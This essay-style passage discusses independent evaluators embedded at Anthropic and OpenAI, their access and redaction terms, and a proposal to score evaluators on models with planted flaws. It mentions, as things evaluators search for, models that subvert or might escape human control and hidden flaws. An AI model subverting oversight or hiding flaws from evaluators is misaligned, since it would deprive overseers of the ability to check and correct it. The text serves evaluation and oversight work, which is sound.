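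On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto its conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators need both expertise and independence. It defines independence fairly concretely, for instance by ruling out evaluators who own Anthropic shares. Expertise includes knowing how evaluations go wrong, but a disclosure form can't prove that an organisation has this knowledge.

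METR's first report from inside Anthropic shows why METR's skill matters so much. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check METR's reasoning against the redacted evidence, so they have to trust its judgement, and METR's independence doesn't show whether that judgement is good.

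OpenAI followed on 16 November with embedded assessments involving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The terms differ by organisation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs, and it will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. But OpenAI approves the staff, can ask for redactions and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

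According to Transluce, OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks protect OpenAI's secrets and, to some extent, the evaluators' independence, but none of the listed checks tests whether the evaluators can find a hidden flaw.

Critics have mostly attacked the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values conversations with employees because they reveal what an evaluator has overlooked. Her complaint is fair, and the fourth team in Marks's game shows how much poor access can hinder a search. But better access doesn't guarantee a good search, since Taylor's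 searchers could examine the models' internal activity and still flagged every decoy.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it hopes to help establish them. One existing draft, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), borrows from independent auditing in other industries and asks evaluators to try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. This would make their work easier to score, since an examiner could give them a claim she knows to be false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She is probably right about the hardest questions, but an evaluator who can't find a planted flaw is unlikely to do better with a flaw that nobody understands.

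Proficiency testing, a method accreditors use for testing laboratories, would suit these organisations. An organiser sends every laboratory the same samples and compares their answers. Laboratories often use it to meet ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard that requires them to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. An independent body could test AI evaluators this way by sending each organisation the same several models, some with planted flaws and some sound, and publishing the hit and false-alarm rates. The developer shouldn't choose the flaws, because it could pick easy ones to make a friendly evaluator look good or nearly impossible ones to discredit a critic.

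Developers could also estimate how many flaws evaluators miss in their ordinary work by having two teams search the same thing separately. OpenAI has instead given its four organisations different tasks. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Dividing the work lets the organisations examine more, but their searches overlap too little to estimate what everyone missed. OpenAI could make that estimate if Apollo searched the same run without seeing METR's findings. It should treat the result as a minimum, though, because the two organisations study similar problems and may well miss the same things.
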